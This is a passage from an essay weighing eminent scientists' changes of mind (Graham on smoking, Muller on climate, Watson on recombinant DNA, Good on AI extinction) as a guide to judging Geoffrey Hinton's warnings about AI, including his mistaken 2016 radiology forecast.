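Evarts Graham was the leading American surgeon of his day. In 1933 he became the first surgeon to cure a patient of lung cancer by removing the whole lung (Dragstedt 1976, *Evarts Ambrose Graham*). He was also a heavy smoker. When his colleague Alton Ochsner pointed out that cigarette sales and lung cancer had risen together, Graham replied that so had the sale of nylon stockings. Ochsner admitted that he couldn't refute this. According to The Parrot and the Igloo's *Stockings and Chairs*, a set of source notes for a book on science denial, Graham also objected that cancer usually appeared in only one lobe of the lungs, although smoke reached every lobe.

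In the late 1940s a medical student named Ernst Wynder asked to study the smoking habits of Graham's patients. According to one account in those notes, Graham agreed partly because he expected the study to disprove a link between smoking and lung cancer. Wynder compared people who had lung cancer with people who didn't. Time's 1957 obituary of Graham, *Medicine*, gives figures for 200 of the cancer patients. Of these, 95.5% had smoked at least a pack a day for 20 years or more, compared with 50% of the patients without lung cancer. Only one of the 200 was a non-smoker, compared with 11% of the other patients. If smoking had nothing to do with the disease, about 22 of the 200 should have been non-smokers.

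Graham, who seldom apologized, told Ochsner that he owed him an apology. He cut down on cigarettes and then quit, in 1951 by most accounts, though CDC's *Ernst L. Wynder, M.D.* gives 1952. He died of lung cancer in 1957.

Other researchers could check the result, and some already had. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, notes that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, two British researchers who also smoked, had expected to blame road tar and car exhausts. They reached the same conclusion as Wynder and Graham within months. Analysed with modern methods, the American study implies that smokers had nearly seven times the lung cancer risk of people who had never smoked, and the British study implies 14 times the risk. Wynder and Graham then painted cigarette tar on mice, and about half of the animals developed tumours.

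The first studies still had a weakness, because they relied on sick people's memories of how much they had smoked. To avoid this, researchers recorded the smoking habits of large groups of people and tracked who died of what. By 1964 they had seven such studies, in which smokers died of lung cancer about 10.8 times as often as non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. An outsider who had accepted Graham's view in 1950 would have been right well before most doctors, many of whom smoked and didn't want to believe that smoking caused lung cancer.

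Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted human-caused global warming after most of his colleagues had. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012), he recalled that three years earlier he had found problems in climate studies that made him doubt the planet was warming at all. He and about a dozen scientists then rebuilt the temperature record. In 2011 he accepted that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of its speed were correct, and in 2012 he concluded that people had caused almost all of it. Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change* reports his team's main result, that land temperatures had risen about 1.5°C since 1753, tracking the growth of greenhouse gases.

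Graham had mocked this kind of evidence, in which two lines rise together. Muller's case was better than the one about stockings, because physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and because volcanic eruptions could account for the sharp dips in the record. The National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic* acknowledged that anyone could download the raw data and try to prove him wrong. It also pointed out that he had gone further than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, which then attributed only "most" of the warming to people. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was that people had caused practically all the warming.

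Muller's conversion made headlines because he had been a colourful critic and because a foundation set up by the oil billionaire Charles Koch had paid for much of the work, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong* explained. But hundreds of climatologists had published the same conclusion years earlier, so one more physicist's agreement should have changed an informed outsider's view only a little. It was more informative that a sceptic with money and the freedom to investigate had looked for the errors he suspected and hadn't found them. Muller also didn't accept every claim made by people who shared his new view. Physics Today (2013) reported him arguing that warming might mean fewer tornadoes, when two senators were blaming it for more.

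### Watson stopped worrying about recombinant DNA

James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, moved the other way, from alarm to calm. By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In one early experiment they gave a common gut bacterium genes that protected it from an antibiotic. Several biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and in April 1974 Watson met with other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draft a response, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

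The letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, which Watson signed, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one kind used animal tumour viruses and the other made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. By the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, Watson was already arguing against restrictions. As politicians and activists joined the debate, he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of" (quoted in the magazine Distillations).

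Watson's second opinion on how dangerous recombinant DNA research was looks better than his first, though he had very little new evidence when he changed his mind. The experiments that tested the danger directly came later in the 1970s, and the American government relaxed its rules as the results came back reassuring. Biologists have since done this research on a very large scale, and nobody has traced an epidemic to it.

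The experiments' safety record doesn't settle whether the pause was silly. The signers had claimed only that nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous. A signer who saw a 2% chance of a serious outbreak could reasonably have wanted a delay of some months, even though the pause would probably look unnecessary in hindsight. The safety record also supports Watson's view a little less than it seems to, because biologists did the early experiments under the containment rules he disliked.

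### Good replaced "survival" with "extinction"

The closest parallel to Hinton is I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. Good opened a paper written in 1965 (Good 1966) by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

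In the 1990s, when he was about eighty, Good wrote a short third-person account of himself, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Existential risk from AI*. He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Good was unusually well equipped to revise his beliefs in light of evidence. He spent much of his career on the mathematics of evidence, including the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Gizmodo recounts that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could still change his mind. But the passage names no experiment or discovery. By the 1990s computers had become much faster, though nothing resembled an ultraintelligent machine. Apparently he had changed his opinion of whether rival countries would hold back, a subject on which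 a statistician has no special authority. Anyone can assess his argument, but there was no result to replicate, and nobody can yet say whether he was right.

### The pattern, and how little it proves

| | New view | What was new | Could others check it? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, about 1950 | Smoking causes lung cancer | Patient interviews, then experiments on mice | Yes, and several teams did | Right |
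| Muller, 2011–12 | People are warming the planet | A rebuilt temperature record | Yes, from public data | Right, as most climatologists already thought |
| Watson, from about 1975 | The alarm over recombinant DNA was a mistake | Very little at the time | Only later | Right about the hazard, debatable about the pause |
| Good, in the 1990s | Ultraintelligent machines probably mean extinction | No new finding that he named | Only the reasoning | Open |

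Graham and Muller, the two clearest successes, gathered data on the exact question they had doubted and then let others examine it. Bengio's shorter timeline partly resembles their reversals, though he didn't collect systematic data. Bengio's and Hinton's fears about control rest more on argument, so in 2023 their reversals were closer to Good's.

The scientists who changed their minds were right in all three settled cases, but people retell these stories because they ended well. Mark Lynas, the campaigner who apologised for opposing genetically modified crops, is another well-known example. Reversals that went badly are also easy to find. C. C. Little, later the tobacco industry's scientific director, moved in the opposite direction from Graham on the same question. Money explains Little's reversal, but not that of Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of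 Charles Darwin and was a firm materialist until séances in the 1860s convinced him that spirits were real. Wallace was sincere, eminent and reluctant, and he trusted what he had seen for himself.

No one has compiled a full list of eminent scientists who changed their minds, including those who turned out to be wrong, so we don't know how often they turn out to be right. But the settled cases suggest asking, of a new one, what the scientist observed and whether people with no connection to them have observed it too.

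### Do old scientists resist new ideas?

Graham was in his mid-sixties when he changed his mind, Muller was 68 and Hinton was 75. Such late changes would be remarkable if the physicist Max Planck was right that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up used to it, not because the opponents are persuaded. If old scientists hardly ever change their minds, it should take extraordinary evidence to persuade one, and a late change of mind should count for more than an early one.

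In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested Planck's claim by tracing what 78 scientists wrote about the theory of evolution between 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and 1869. According to Hektoen International, age had no influence on acceptance of the theory, but other accounts describe a small effect. A later study found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones. That may be because a geologist with a secure reputation risks less by backing an idea that might fail.

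Some evidence favours Planck. Research on the life sciences found that after a star researcher died, the star's collaborators published much less, while outsiders published more and new people entered the field. But this could happen even if the star had been open-minded, because a dominant figure's presence alone can discourage newcomers.

So Hinton's age adds little weight to his change of mind. The studies don't match his case perfectly, since they looked at scientists accepting somebody else's theory, whereas Hinton had to revise his opinion of his own work. That is probably harder, but because of attachment to the work rather than age.

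### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Hinton's greatest success came from working on neural networks for decades while much of the field thought them a dead end. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered one in an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, against 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had switched to his approach. This is strong evidence that he can judge what neural networks will be able to learn, even when most experts disagree. It does less to settle the present dispute, because LeCun backed the same unpopular method through the same years and was equally right.

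Hinton's most famous failed prediction dates from 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

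Ten years later there are more radiologists. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reported that American government forecasters expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The New Republic's writer, a doctor training in radiology, knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

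The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates what Hinton predicted from what he recommended. The prediction, that machines would read scans better than doctors, has held up fairly well. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance and calls radiology the hot spot for AI in medicine. The recommendation assumed that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists.

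Hinton conceded in June 2026 that he had been "way early" and gave two reasons, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes. One was that hospitals did more scans because scans became cheaper.

radiologists needed = scans to be read ÷ scans each radiologist can read

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 scans a day and each radiologist can read 50, so it needs 20 radiologists. If AI lets each radiologist read 80, it needs only 12 or 13. But if faster and cheaper reading doubles the number of scans to 2,000, it needs 25. More scans also require more people to run the machines. This fits *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), which describes a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those technicians aren't radiologists, though a reader could easily think so from the headline.

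Hinton's other reason was that he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans, whereas most radiologists do a good deal of other work too.

Hinton's mistake about the demand for scans is not direct evidence about whether people can control a machine cleverer than they are, so Townhall, a conservative opinion site, goes too far in taking the episode as a warning against regulating AI on the strength of anyone's predictions. But the episode does show where Hinton's judgement is weaker. He was roughly right about what the networks would learn to do and wrong about how hospitals and patients would respond, and his estimate of AI risk depends on both kinds of judgement. Readers can't correct for his errors by simply moving all his forecasts earlier or later, because he expected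 the end of radiology too soon but, by his own account, had expected machines to match the brain too late.

The radiology forecast also shows that a lack of objections from fellow experts can mean little. Bengio and Rich Sutton, another pioneer of machine learning, were on stage with Hinton in 2016, and Gans recalls no pushback from either. Both knew a great deal about neural networks, but Hinton's mistake was about hospitals.
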